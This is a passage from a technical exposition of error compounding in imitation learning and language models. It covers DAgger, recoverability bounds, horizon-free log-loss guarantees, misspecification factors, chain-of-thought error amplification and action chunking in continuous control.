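The guarantee is that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $H$, at least one of the policies has a per-step error on its own inputs close to that of the best single policy on all the collected data. That best policy may be poor, because it has to handle both the expert's states and the odd ones, which a small model may be unable to do. Ross and colleagues also assume in their proof that the training loss is well-behaved (strongly convex), which is not generally true of deep neural networks. Later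 methods adapt the idea to language models, where the expert would have to continue the model's own flawed draft as a good writer would.

Even if a learner has a low error rate on its own inputs, its total cost depends on how much each error adds. Recoverability, written $\mu$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver can return a car to the middle of the lane in three steps, and each step off center adds 1 to the cost, then $\mu$ is about 3. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$.

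The resulting bound follows from handing the run from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Start with a run in which the expert takes all $H$ steps. Then let the learner take the first step and the expert the rest, then let the learner take the first two, and so on until the learner takes them all. Each change replaces the expert's action with the learner's at one step, in a state that the learner reached, and the expert finishes the run. If the two actions agree, the cost is the same, and if they differ it rises by at most $\mu$. Over all $H$ steps,

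$$J(\text{learner})\;\le\;J(\text{expert})+\mu H\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the average error rate on the learner's own inputs. For 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and $\mu=3$, the extra cost is at most 0.3, against 10 under the quadratic bound. If $\mu$ is as large as $H$, the bound is quadratic again.

Recoverability describes how well the expert could recover from a mistake, while the repair rate in the two-state chain described earlier measures how often the model does recover. A model that has never seen a recovery can fail even in situations where recovering is easy. A small $\mu$ therefore does not help a cloned policy by itself, because the bound also requires a low error rate on the inputs the learner itself encounters.

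### The tests of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In Super Tux Kart, a linear model used a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen to steer a kart on a floating track where it could fall off anywhere. A person provided about 1,000 steering examples per round. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly alike and showed few recoveries. According to Bagnell, the cloned policy fell three or four times per lap. The DAgger policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes in new policies gradually, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

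In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the score was the average distance covered in a stage of about 4,200 to 4,300 units. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its examples never showed how to escape from right beside an obstacle. DAgger put Mario in those positions and recorded the actions the planner would take. Its policies averaged 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved with each round.

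The handwriting task is the closest to generating text, and the gain there was small. The model read a word letter by letter, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. Guessing every letter separately gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct one supplied during training, gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that the previous guess is a small part of the input, since the model always has the image of the current letter to correct its reading. A language model has no such outside signal when it writes an essay, although a question or document in its context can serve a similar purpose.

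All three tests used simple linear models with few examples, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about large networks. They do show that more demonstrations of the same kind can fail to correct drift, and that demonstrations from the learner's own states can correct it.

### When asking the expert does not help

In 2020 Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the $H^2$ can come from the problem itself rather than from the method. They considered a finite set of $|S|$ states in which seeing the expert act in one state reveals nothing about any other. The learner has $N$ demonstrations. In the worst case, any method whatever loses on the order of

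$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N},$$

and behavior cloning does no worse than that when the expert is consistent. The limit also applies if the learner can interact with the environment for $N$ runs and ask the expert for advice at every step, as DAgger does.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains how rare mistakes can produce quadratic loss. At any step, the learner has a chance of about $|S|/N$ of meeting a state that the demonstrations missed. It has to guess there, and every action except the expert's leads to a bad state that yields no reward for the rest of the run. The chance of being stuck by step $t$ is about $|S|t/N$, so the total loss over $H$ steps is proportional to $|S|H^2/N$. Expert advice in the bad state reveals nothing about how to act in the other states, so the learner gets the most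 information by following the expert at every step, which produces ordinary demonstrations.

This limit is stronger than the one from Ross and Bagnell's fork, where a cloned policy makes no mistakes after seeing the expert choose once. The fork shows how much loss a given error rate can cause, but not how large the error rate has to be.

The result depends on a bad state from which even the expert can't return, so $\mu$, the most one mistake can add to the loss if the expert acts afterward, is of order $H$. Drivers can usually return to the lane, and Rajaraman and colleagues allowed for such recovery in their work on the value of interaction. A learner that can query the expert then loses on the order of $\mu|S|H/N$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner with only demonstrations still loses on the order of $|S|H^2/N$ in the worst case, even when $\mu$ is as small as 1. In the problem that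 proves this, only one of at least $H$ possible actions leads out of the bad state, and the demonstrations never show it. With 50 states, 100 steps, 10,000 runs and $\mu=2$, the formulas give a loss of about 1 with queries and 50 without them, ignoring constant factors.

Knowing how actions change the state also helps, because the learner can plan a way back that it was never shown. For a consistent expert, this reduces the loss to the order of $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, or about 5 in the same example. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the exponent 3/2 cannot be lowered in general.

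These formulas do not carry over directly to text. Each prefix is a separate state, so the number of states grows exponentially with length and a bound proportional to $|S|$ becomes useless. A language model succeeds only because what it learns from one prefix applies to others. One result in the same work on interaction allows for this generalization. If the expert follows the same linear rule at every step, each demonstration supplies $H$ examples of that rule instead of one example for each of $H$ rules. The error rate falls by a factor of about $H$, and the loss grows linearly with the horizon even without queries. A language model also uses the same weights at every position, but it is not a linear classifier, so the theorem does not cover it.

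## When good next-token prediction controls the whole sequence

The quadratic bound limits how much harm a given per-step error can do, but how small training makes that error depends on the loss. Language models are trained with log loss, and summing this loss over the tokens gives a loss on the whole sequence.

### One loss for the whole text

Take a three-token text, and suppose a model gives its tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole text is their product, 0.36. The log losses on the tokens are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and their sum, 1.02, is $-\log 0.36$. In general, for a text $a_1, \dots, a_H$ that answers a prompt $x$,

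$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}) = -\log P^{\pi}(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $P^{\pi}$ gives the probability that it writes exactly this text in a rollout. The two sides agree even though teacher forcing supplies every prefix, because a rollout that produces this text has to pass through the same prefixes. Training with log loss therefore picks the model that makes the training texts most probable as wholes, a method called maximum likelihood.

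Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed what this implies for long chains. Let $\Pi$ be the model class, meaning the set of models that training can choose from, and $|\Pi|$ the number of models in it. Let $\pi^\star$ be the target that wrote the $n$ independent training sequences, and $\hat\pi$ the model that training returns. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over sequences $o$ is

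$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{o}\left(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap. If $\Pi$ contains the target, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound above does not depend on the horizon because each sequence counts as one draw in the proof, however long it is. Suppose a wrong model $\pi$ is at squared distance $D^2$ from the target. For a sequence drawn from the target, the average of $\sqrt{P^{\pi}(o)/P^{\pi^\star}(o)}$ is exactly $1-D^2/2$. The product of this quantity over $n$ independent sequences therefore has average $(1-D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Training can return $\pi$ only if $\pi$ makes the data at least as probable as the target does, which means the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, this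 happens with probability at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Summing this probability over all models in the class gives at most $|\Pi|e^{-nD^2/2}$, which equals $\delta$ when $D^2$ equals the bound.

The Hellinger distance limits the shortfall in any quality score between 0 and 1 because it is at least as large as the total-variation distance, $\frac12\sum_o |P(o)-Q(o)|$, which limits the gap between the model's and the target's average scores. Writing $|P-Q|$ as $|\sqrt P-\sqrt Q|\,(\sqrt P+\sqrt Q)$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the total-variation distance is at most $D_H(P,Q)$. With a million candidate models, 100,000 training sequences and $\delta=0.01$, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.00037 and the distance at most 0.019, so the model's average score is within 0.019 of the target's, regardless of text length. If the target always continues the same prefix in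 the same way, the shortfall is at most $4D_H^2$, or about 0.0015.

A neural network has infinitely many parameter settings, so the count $|\Pi|$ does not apply directly. Foster and colleagues replace it with the number of settings needed to closely approximate all the others. For simple families of models, this adds at most a logarithm of the horizon.

### Why the quadratic bound was too pessimistic

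The earlier fork example still holds, but log loss makes its combination of a small per-step error and a large total loss harder to reach. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the model would disagree with the expert somewhere in one of every 1,000 expert runs. If it disagrees at all 100 steps of that run, its per-step error is 0.001 and the quadratic bound gives a loss of 10. If it disagrees at only one step, the per-step error is 0.00001 and the bound gives 0.1. The true loss is at most 0.1 in both cases, because the model matches the expert throughout 999 of every 1,000 runs and loses at most 100 on the other.

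Drift does not change this figure. As in the side-by-side comparison of texts, the two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance that a disagreement occurs is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting. Foster and colleagues base their proof on this symmetry.

### Where the horizon comes back

The loss can still grow with the horizon $H$ through the total reward and the number of candidate models. If every step earns between 0 and 1, the total reward $R$ can be as large as $H$, and a single departure from the target can lose all of it. With separate parameters for each of 100 steps and ten possible rules per step, there are $10^{100}$ candidate models. The logarithm of that number is 230, compared with 2.3 if all steps share one rule. The table gives the resulting losses from Foster and colleagues for targets that always act the same way in the same state. It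 omits constants, and $\Pi_h$ is the set of rules available at step $h$.

| Scoring | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most $R$ | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $HR\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |
| Up to 1 per step, so $R=H$ | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H^2\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert)/n$ |

The lower right cell matches the $H^2$ limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the same weights at every position, so they belong in the left column. There, asking the expert for corrections brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues prove that any method, with or without queries, loses on the order of $H/n$ on some problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, even though the expert could recover from any mistake there with a loss of 1. Queries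 can still help for other reasons. In one example from Foster and colleagues, the expert's opening move is too complicated to copy from a reasonable amount of data, but correcting a poor opening at the next step is easy to learn.

These rates worsen if the target varies its choices, as writers do. If each step is scored, the worst-case loss becomes $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$, so the number of training sequences must grow as $H^2$ to keep the loss fixed. If the whole text gets one score, the loss still has no explicit dependence on length.

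Changing the loss function can also make the error bound depend on the horizon $H$ again. The standard analysis of 0-1 loss, which counts wrong choices, gives a bound $H$ times larger than the log-loss bound. Foster and colleagues found that this gap closes if the expert is consistent and some candidate fits every training example perfectly, since zero mistakes per step also means zero flawed sequences. If even the best candidate makes a few mistakes, the factor of $H$ returns for 0-1 loss but not for log loss. This is partly a difference in units, because they average the remaining mistakes over steps but sum the remaining log loss over the sequence. A more practical difference is that 0-1 loss cannot teach a model to spread its probability over several good continuations.

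### Tests on walking, a video game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training an imitator with the same architecture as the expert but newly initialized weights, so the model class was sure to contain the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled rewards to keep the expert's average at 1 or below for every horizon. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk by applying forces at its joints, the gap between imitator and expert was about the same at every horizon. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the gap shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples of the same skill.

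On Walker2d, the estimated Hellinger distance tracked the reward closely during one training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps. It remained a good guide to the reward when the researchers trained with squared error instead of log loss.

In the language test, a small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. It scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of training strings fixed, the gap to the expert did grow with the number of brackets to write. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex model. They show that the size of the expert's weights, a rough proxy for complexity, also grew with length. The same explanation fits a car-steering game, where the gap and the weights both grew mildly.

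The explanation is plausible but came after the result. The bound does not account for how hard a longer task is to learn, and longer texts are often harder to produce. A long proof, for example, needs more planning than a short one. Quality can therefore still fall with length even though the bound does not contain $H$. The bound rules out only the part of the fall that chaining alone would cause.

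### When no model in the class matches the target

So far the class has contained the target. Misspecification is the case where it does not, and there the guarantee changes form. Rohatgi and colleagues ask for a learner whose output satisfies

$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^\star})\;\le\;C_{\text{apx}}\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^\star})+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n).$$

The minimum, written $\varepsilon^2$ below, is the squared distance of the best model in the class. The last term shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. The approximation factor $C_{\text{apx}}$ measures how much worse the learner may do than the best model, even with unlimited data.

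For plain log loss, the factor can be of order $H$. An example adapted from one of their proofs has texts of 1,000 tokens, each token either "a" or "b". The target writes all a's, except on one prompt in 20,000, where it writes all b's. The class contains two models:

- Model A is perfect except on those rare prompts, where it gives "b" only a 1% chance at each step.
- Model B is perfect on the rare prompts, but on a different 23% of prompts it starts with "b" one time in five.

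Model A fails on 0.005% of prompts and model B on 4.6%. But model A's log loss on each rare prompt is 4.6 for each of 1,000 tokens, or 4,605 in all, which averages 0.23 over all prompts. Model B's average is 0.05, so training selects model B, even though its squared Hellinger distance is 0.049, nearly 500 times model A's $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$. If model A gave "b" no chance, its log loss would be infinite and training would select model B however rare those prompts were, so the ratio between the two squared distances would have no upper limit.

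This failure comes from how log loss counts errors, not from drift. Log loss penalizes every improbable token in a long text, while one bad text can lower an average score only once. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, show that sharing parameters does not prevent the failure. Their model uses a single adjustable number at every position. One setting reproduces the common texts exactly and fails only on a context with probability $1/H$. Maximum likelihood instead picks a setting that fits the rare context but does badly on the common texts, again losing a factor of order $H$.

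### Repairs and their limits

Rohatgi and colleagues change log-loss training in two ways. To remove the infinite penalties, they mix a tiny share of the target's own probabilities into the model's before taking the logarithm. This requires knowing the target's probabilities, as when a large model trains a smaller one. To guard against unlucky samples, they also train on several separate parts of the data and choose among the results by a more robust comparison. The factor is then about $H$, up to logarithms.

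Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that builds the model one position at a time can improve on a factor of order $H$ in general. When each step has its own parameters, the theorem covers every loss that adds up over tokens, even if the learner knows the target completely. Its practical importance is uncertain, because the best model in the proof's example has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the target. For 1,000 tokens that is about $10^{-301}$, which is still negligible when multiplied by 1,000. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and leave finding a stronger example as an open problem.

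Methods that look at whole sequences can avoid the growth. The $\rho$-estimator, from statistics, compares every candidate with every rival. For each training text, it divides the candidate's probability of the whole text by the rival's to get a ratio $x$, then adds $(1-\sqrt{x})/(1+\sqrt{x})$ to the candidate's penalty. It picks the candidate whose largest total penalty against any rival is smallest. Each text adds between −1 and 1, so no single text can dominate. In the example, model B gains at most 0.00005 per prompt from the rare texts and loses about 0.013 on the others, so the estimator picks model A. Its factor is constant, whatever the horizon. The comparison takes little compute for a handful of candidates, and Rohatgi and colleagues use it to choose among their repaired models. It is impractical for a neural network because it would require searching over all pairs of models at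 once.

Rohatgi and colleagues study whether a fast algorithm could do as well for autoregressive linear models, which score each possible next token by a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. A language model's last layer scores tokens the same way, but the model also learns the features. They assume that no fast algorithm can recover a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, a standard assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor, or any factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of $H$ (strictly, of the larger of $H$ and the number of features). The result does not rule out a factor of $\sqrt H$ or $H^{0.1}$.

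In November 2026 Jiang and colleagues closed much of that gap for texts made of two tokens. Their algorithm reduces the weight of training texts that have too much influence on the parameters, and adds back a fraction $\tau$ of the ordinary log-loss gradient to guide the search. This leaves one error term proportional to $1/\tau$ and another, from the extreme texts, proportional to $\tau H$. The two balance at $\tau=1/\sqrt H$, which gives a factor of order $\sqrt H$, or the number of features if that is smaller. They also prove that no polynomial-time method that returns a model from the class can guarantee a factor better than order $\sqrt H$ regardless of the number of features, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Efficient methods that return something outside the class might still do better.

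The table applies these factors to the same case, $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$ and $H=1{,}000$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the error from finite data.

| Learner | Factor | Squared distance | Largest shortfall in a 0-to-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho$-estimator | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Algorithm of Jiang and colleagues | 32 | 0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Repaired log loss | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

At 10,000 tokens, the last row would allow a squared distance of 1 and a shortfall of 1, so the guarantee would be empty.

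*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the growth comes from the choice of distance. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P^{\pi^\star}/P^{\pi})$ over the target's texts, which log loss minimizes. Under this divergence, the approximation factor is a constant close to 1. The horizon instead appears in the error from finite data, which scales as $H\log|\Pi|/n$, so more data can reduce it.

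The mathematics is sound, but measuring error differently does not improve the generated text. In the two-model example, the divergence is 0.23 for model A and 0.05 for model B. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the better model by that standard, yet model B still fails 920 times as often as model A. The result is more useful as a conditional guarantee. If some model in the class has a small divergence from the target over whole texts, minimizing log loss will find one nearly as good, and its average score will be close to the target's. The problem arises when every good model fails completely on a few long texts.

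### Are language models misspecified?

Language models are almost certainly misspecified in the strict sense, since no network of fixed size exactly reproduces the process that produced the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues give this example and that of a small model trained to imitate a larger one. Neither they nor the two 2026 papers measure how far the best available model is from its target.

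The distance may be too large for these theorems to apply. Suppose that the squared Hellinger distance between the model's and the target's next-token probabilities is $s$ after every prefix. Over $H$ tokens, the squared distance between whole texts is $2-2(1-s/2)^H$, which is 0.79 when $s=0.001$ and $H=1{,}000$. Multiplying this by any factor above 2.6 gives more than 2, the largest possible value, so the guarantee rules nothing out. To keep the squared whole-text distance at 0.0001 over 1,000 tokens, $s$ would have to be about $10^{-7}$.

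A model's distribution over whole texts can be far from that of its sources without its texts being poor. For example, a model that prefers "big" where its sources prefer "large" is no less accurate. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt that this notion of misspecification is the right one for pre-training on general text. Foster and colleagues expect that the compounding seen in practice comes from the difficulty of learning the distribution well, because of limits in architecture, data or optimization, rather than from next-token prediction itself. The theorems are consistent with that view, and the bracket experiment gives it some support, because quality fell with length even though the model class contained the target.

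## Stability: when an error shrinks, persists or grows

The guarantees for log loss limit how often a model's sequences depart from the target's, but not how far. The size of a departure depends on what later steps do to an error. Suppose that each step multiplies the error it receives by a factor $r$ and adds a new error $b$ of its own. If $e_k$ is the error after step $k$, then

$$e_{k+1} = r\,e_k + b.$$

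A chain that starts with no error has, after $H$ steps,

$$e_H = b\,(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{H-1}).$$

If $r$ is below 1, the sum never exceeds $1/(1-r)$, so the error stays bounded however long the chain runs. If $r$ equals 1, the error is $bH$ (error accumulation). If $r$ is above 1, the sum equals $(r^H-1)/(r-1)$ and the error grows exponentially (error amplification).

The factor $r$ also determines which steps contribute most to the final error. In a 50-step chain with $r=1.1$, the first ten steps cause 62% of it. With $r=1$ they cause 20%, and with $r=0.9$ about 1%. Halving $b$ doubles the usable length of a chain with $r=1$, but adds only about seven steps to a long chain with $r=1.1$.

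In real chains, $r$ is rarely the same at every step. In the 7 × 26 example, only the multiplication by ten magnified an error. A step with a large factor magnifies an error only once. Exponential growth requires the product of the factors to keep growing as the chain gets longer.

### What a chain of thought gains and risks

Zhang and colleagues work out where $r$ comes from in a chain of thought. At each of the chain's $K$ steps, the chain rule described earlier forms a question, and the answer map $f$, which represents the language model, answers it. A second answer map, $g$, answers every question correctly.

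Let $Q_f$ be the last question the chain reaches when the model answers every step, and $Q_g$ the last question when every answer is correct. For 7 × 26, $Q_g$ is 140 + 42. The theory covers only problems that the chain rule would solve if every answer were correct, so the right answer to the problem $x$ is also the right answer to $Q_g$. If the loss $\ell$ obeys the triangle inequality, the model's loss on $x$ satisfies

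$$\ell\big(f(Q_f),\,g(x)\big)\;\le\;\ell\big(f(Q_f),\,f(Q_g)\big)+\ell\big(f(Q_g),\,g(Q_g)\big).$$

The first term on the right, averaged over test problems, is the trajectory-mismatch risk (TMR), the harm from arriving at a different last question. The second term, averaged the same way, is the oracle-trajectory risk (OTR), the model's error on the last question of a correctly guided chain. Suppose the model returns 48 for 7 × 6 and its sums always come out one too low. It answers 187 to 140 + 48, and would answer 181 to the correct last question, 140 + 42. The mismatch term is 6 and the oracle term is 1, but the actual error is 5 because the two mistakes partly cancel.

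The OTR reflects the benefit of a chain, because the chain rule turns an unfamiliar problem such as 7 × 26 into familiar ones. Results from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another, bound the OTR by the sum of the training error, a measure of how far the last questions are from the training questions, and a term that does not depend on the model. Mistakes before the last question are the drawback of a chain, and they affect the TMR but not the OTR.

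### When the cost has no limit

A model that is nearly right on every question can still have a large TMR. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any maximum loss $M$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there are examples where the model's answer is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one on every possible question and the OTR is exactly zero, yet the TMR is $M$. This can happen when only one of the model, the loss and the chain rule is unstable, meaning that a tiny change in its input can cause a large change in its output, even if the other two are arbitrarily stable.

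- An unstable model: the correct answer is zero almost everywhere, but enormous at one isolated point. A tiny error on the first question shifts the last question from zero to exactly that point. The model then gives the correct answer to the wrong question.
- An unstable loss: any answer that is not exactly right costs $M$. The model's last answer is off by a minute amount and gets the full penalty.
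- An unstable chain rule: the second question depends on whether the first answer is exactly zero. The model answers $\varepsilon$ instead, so the chain takes the other branch and never returns.

The isolated point is contrived, but the other two cases are common. An examiner who accepts only one answer uses an unstable loss, and a proof that splits into cases depending on whether some quantity is zero follows an unstable chain rule.

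### The amplification factor

Stability limits how much loss the errors can cause. A Lipschitz constant is the most an output can change per unit of change in the input. Let $\lambda$, $\phi$ and $\delta$ be the Lipschitz constants of the loss, the model and each step of the chain rule, where $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are totals over all the inputs. Let $d$ be the largest distance between the model's answer and the correct answer on any question.

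Now compare the model's chain with the correct one, and let $\Delta_k$ be the distance between their $k$-th questions. The first questions agree, so $\Delta_1=0$. The answers to question $k$ differ by at most $\phi\Delta_k+d$, where $\phi\Delta_k$ comes from the difference in the questions and $d$ from the model's own error. If the next question depends on that answer,

$$\Delta_{k+1}\;\le\;\delta(\phi\Delta_k+d)\;=\;\phi\delta\,\Delta_k+\delta d.$$

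This is the recursion from the start of the section, with $r=\phi\delta$ and $b=\delta d$. Carrying it to the last question and then through the model and the loss gives

$$\text{TMR}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda\phi\delta}{2}\,\alpha_K(\phi,\delta)\,d,$$

where $\alpha_K$ is the amplification factor. If $\delta=1$, it is the sum $1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-2}$.

| Model's constant $\phi$ | $K=11$ | $K=51$ | $K=101$ |
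|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | 137,796 |

Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between two numbers, for which $\lambda=2$, and the model is never off by more than 0.001. Over 51 steps, the bound on the TMR is 0.009 for $\phi=0.9$, 0.05 for $\phi=1$ and 1.28 for $\phi=1.1$.

The product $\phi\delta$ does not always settle the matter, because a question can also depend directly on the previous question. Take a chain of thought about a loan, in which each sub-question restates the balance with 10% interest added. An error in the balance grows by 10% at every step without ever passing through the model's answers, so a model that damps errors has no chance to damp this one. The exact factor allows for the worst mixture of the two kinds of step:

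$$\alpha_K=\max_{1\le n\le K-1}\;\delta^{K-1-n}\,\big(1+r+\dots+r^{n-1}\big),\qquad r=\phi\delta.$$

In the worst case, the first $n$ new questions depend on answers, which lets in the model's errors, and the remaining $K-1-n$ copy and magnify the previous question. Copying raises the worst-case error above the plain sum only when the model damps errors and the chain rule magnifies them ($\phi<1<\delta$). Otherwise, the plain sum is correct. If the model halves errors in the questions it reads ($\phi=0.5$) and the chain rule magnifies them by 10% ($\delta=1.1$), the product is 0.55 and the plain sum stays below 2.3 at any length. But for $K=51$, three answer-dependent steps followed by 47 copying steps give a factor of 163, which grows by 10% with each further copying step. With $\phi=1.5$ and $\delta=0.5$, the factor never exceeds 4.

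Zhang and colleagues also construct, for every choice of constants, a chain that reaches the bound exactly. The model in this chain errs by the full amount $d$ on every question before the last, always in the same direction. Errors of mixed sign would partly cancel, so the bound limits the final error but predicts it poorly.

The theory makes several assumptions that don't match a working language model. It fixes the number of steps in advance, but a model determines when to stop as it generates text. It also treats the chain rule and the answer map as deterministic, although models usually sample their tokens. Zhang and colleagues expect randomness to complicate the notation without changing the conclusions. Finally, they take the chain rule as given, while a language model generates its own next question and learns the chain rule and the answer map together.

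The most restrictive assumption is that the model must be close to the truth on every question. $d$ is a worst case over all possible inputs, while training only makes errors small on average over typical ones. One very wrong answer to an unusual question makes $d$ large and the bound useless. The theory also leaves open how to measure distance between questions. If the distance between two texts is 0 when they match exactly and 1 otherwise, then $d$ equals 1 if the model gets any question wrong, and the bound allows the largest possible loss.

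### Why continuous actions are harder than tokens

The horizon-free guarantees for tokens require a learner that often matches its target exactly, which is rarely possible with a force or a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* illustrates this with a learner that sees $n$ noiseless samples of an unknown curve whose slope is at most 1. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the curve, but in the worst case its chance of matching the curve exactly at a new point is zero. Every step then counts as a mistake, so a bound based on the number of mistakes guarantees nothing useful. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error enters the chain as $b$, and a factor $r$ above 1 amplifies it.

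The paper also proves that such amplification can be unavoidable in systems that look benign. Control theorists use "stable" more strictly than Zhang and colleagues. They mean that if two runs start slightly apart, or receive slightly different actions, the gap between them shrinks exponentially after a limited initial rise. In the paper's main theorem, the system is stable in this strict sense both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is smooth and always acts the same way in the same state.

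From $n$ demonstrations, a learner can copy this expert with a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's own states. In use, though, its error on some system in the family is at least of order

$$1.05^H\,\epsilon_n,$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the learned policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result applies to any method that learns only from demonstrations, even one that knows how its performance will be scored. It has two main conditions:

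- The learner does not know the dynamics, that is, how actions change the state.
- Its policy is "simple": smooth, dependent only on the current state, and with any added noise the same in every state.

The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. Each has a visible coordinate, which varies in the demonstrations, and a hidden one, which is always zero in demonstrations near the resting point. In system A, the hidden coordinate would grow by a factor of 1.5 per step without its coupling to the visible coordinate. In system B, it flips sign and shrinks to 0.875 of its size at each step. These figures are for one setting of the construction. The expert's actions cancel the coupling, so a learner that copies the visible behavior cancels it too.

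That leaves the learner's own reaction to the hidden coordinate. Near the resting point, a smooth policy acts like a fixed gain $a$, so the hidden coordinate is multiplied at each step by $1.5+a$ in system A and by $-0.875+a$ in system B. Errors shrink only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires $a$ between −2.5 and −0.5 in system A, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system B. No single gain works for both. Even with the best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, errors grow by about 19% per step in either system once a small mistake elsewhere pushes the hidden coordinate off zero.

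The expert avoids this problem because it knows which system it is in. A learner that did nothing would also avoid it, since both systems are stable on their own, but it would imitate the expert poorly.

If the system is unstable without control, the error is at least of order $2^H\epsilon_n$ until it reaches a constant size, for every learning method and every kind of policy. The theorem requires the number of state dimensions to be at least roughly proportional to the logarithm of the horizon.

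### Richer policies, longer chunks and noisier demonstrations

The construction for stable systems can fail when the learner is not restricted to simple policies. For example, suppose a system multiplies a single coordinate $x$ at each step by a fixed factor, either 1.2 or −1.2, and the learner does not know which. Any fixed gain fails for at least one of the two. A policy that alternates between adding $-1.2x$ and adding $1.2x$ succeeds, because one of the two cancels the motion exactly. An initial error of 0.001 grows to at most 0.0024 before the next action removes it. Choosing between the two actions at random also works most of the time, since each step has an even chance of bringing the state to zero.

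Simulations of the hard stable system in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* are consistent with this. Under ordinary behavior cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in rollouts rose. Random actions gave better rollouts than any learned policy. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing several actions at a time did better still.

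In action chunking, a policy observes the state, predicts several actions, and carries them all out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that, in a system that is stable when left alone, long enough chunks keep the total squared deviation from the expert's path to at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and this constant does not depend on the horizon. The proof also assumes that the chunk comes from a policy that would stabilize some simulated system, which need not resemble the real one.

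During a chunk, the policy cannot react to its own errors, so the system's natural damping shrinks them. The chunk must be long enough for this shrinkage to outweigh the policy's reaction at the next observation. If that reaction can magnify an error 20-fold and the system multiplies the error by 0.8 at each step, 14 actions are enough. A 400-fold reaction requires 27, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the magnification. The policy has to execute the whole chunk, because predicting 14 actions and using only the first lets it react to its errors at every step.

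In the paper's tests on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool, the same trained models succeeded far more often when they executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Robot arms suit the theory because a built-in controller tracks each commanded position and damps deviations. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

Such systems need different demonstrations. The paper's method adds random noise to the expert's actions but records the action the expert intended. The learner trains on a mix of these runs and undisturbed ones. For smooth systems that the expert can stabilize, the squared deviation is then at most proportional to the horizon times the squared error on the demonstrations. The noise works because it pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data include recoveries where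 the learner most needs them. On HalfCheetah, the method matched DAgger without running the learned policy to collect data. It performed very poorly when the noisy actions were recorded instead.

Plain behavior cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread out enough. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves a bound proportional to the horizon in that case, again for smooth policies and an expert that stabilizes the system.

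### Does chunking work by damping errors?

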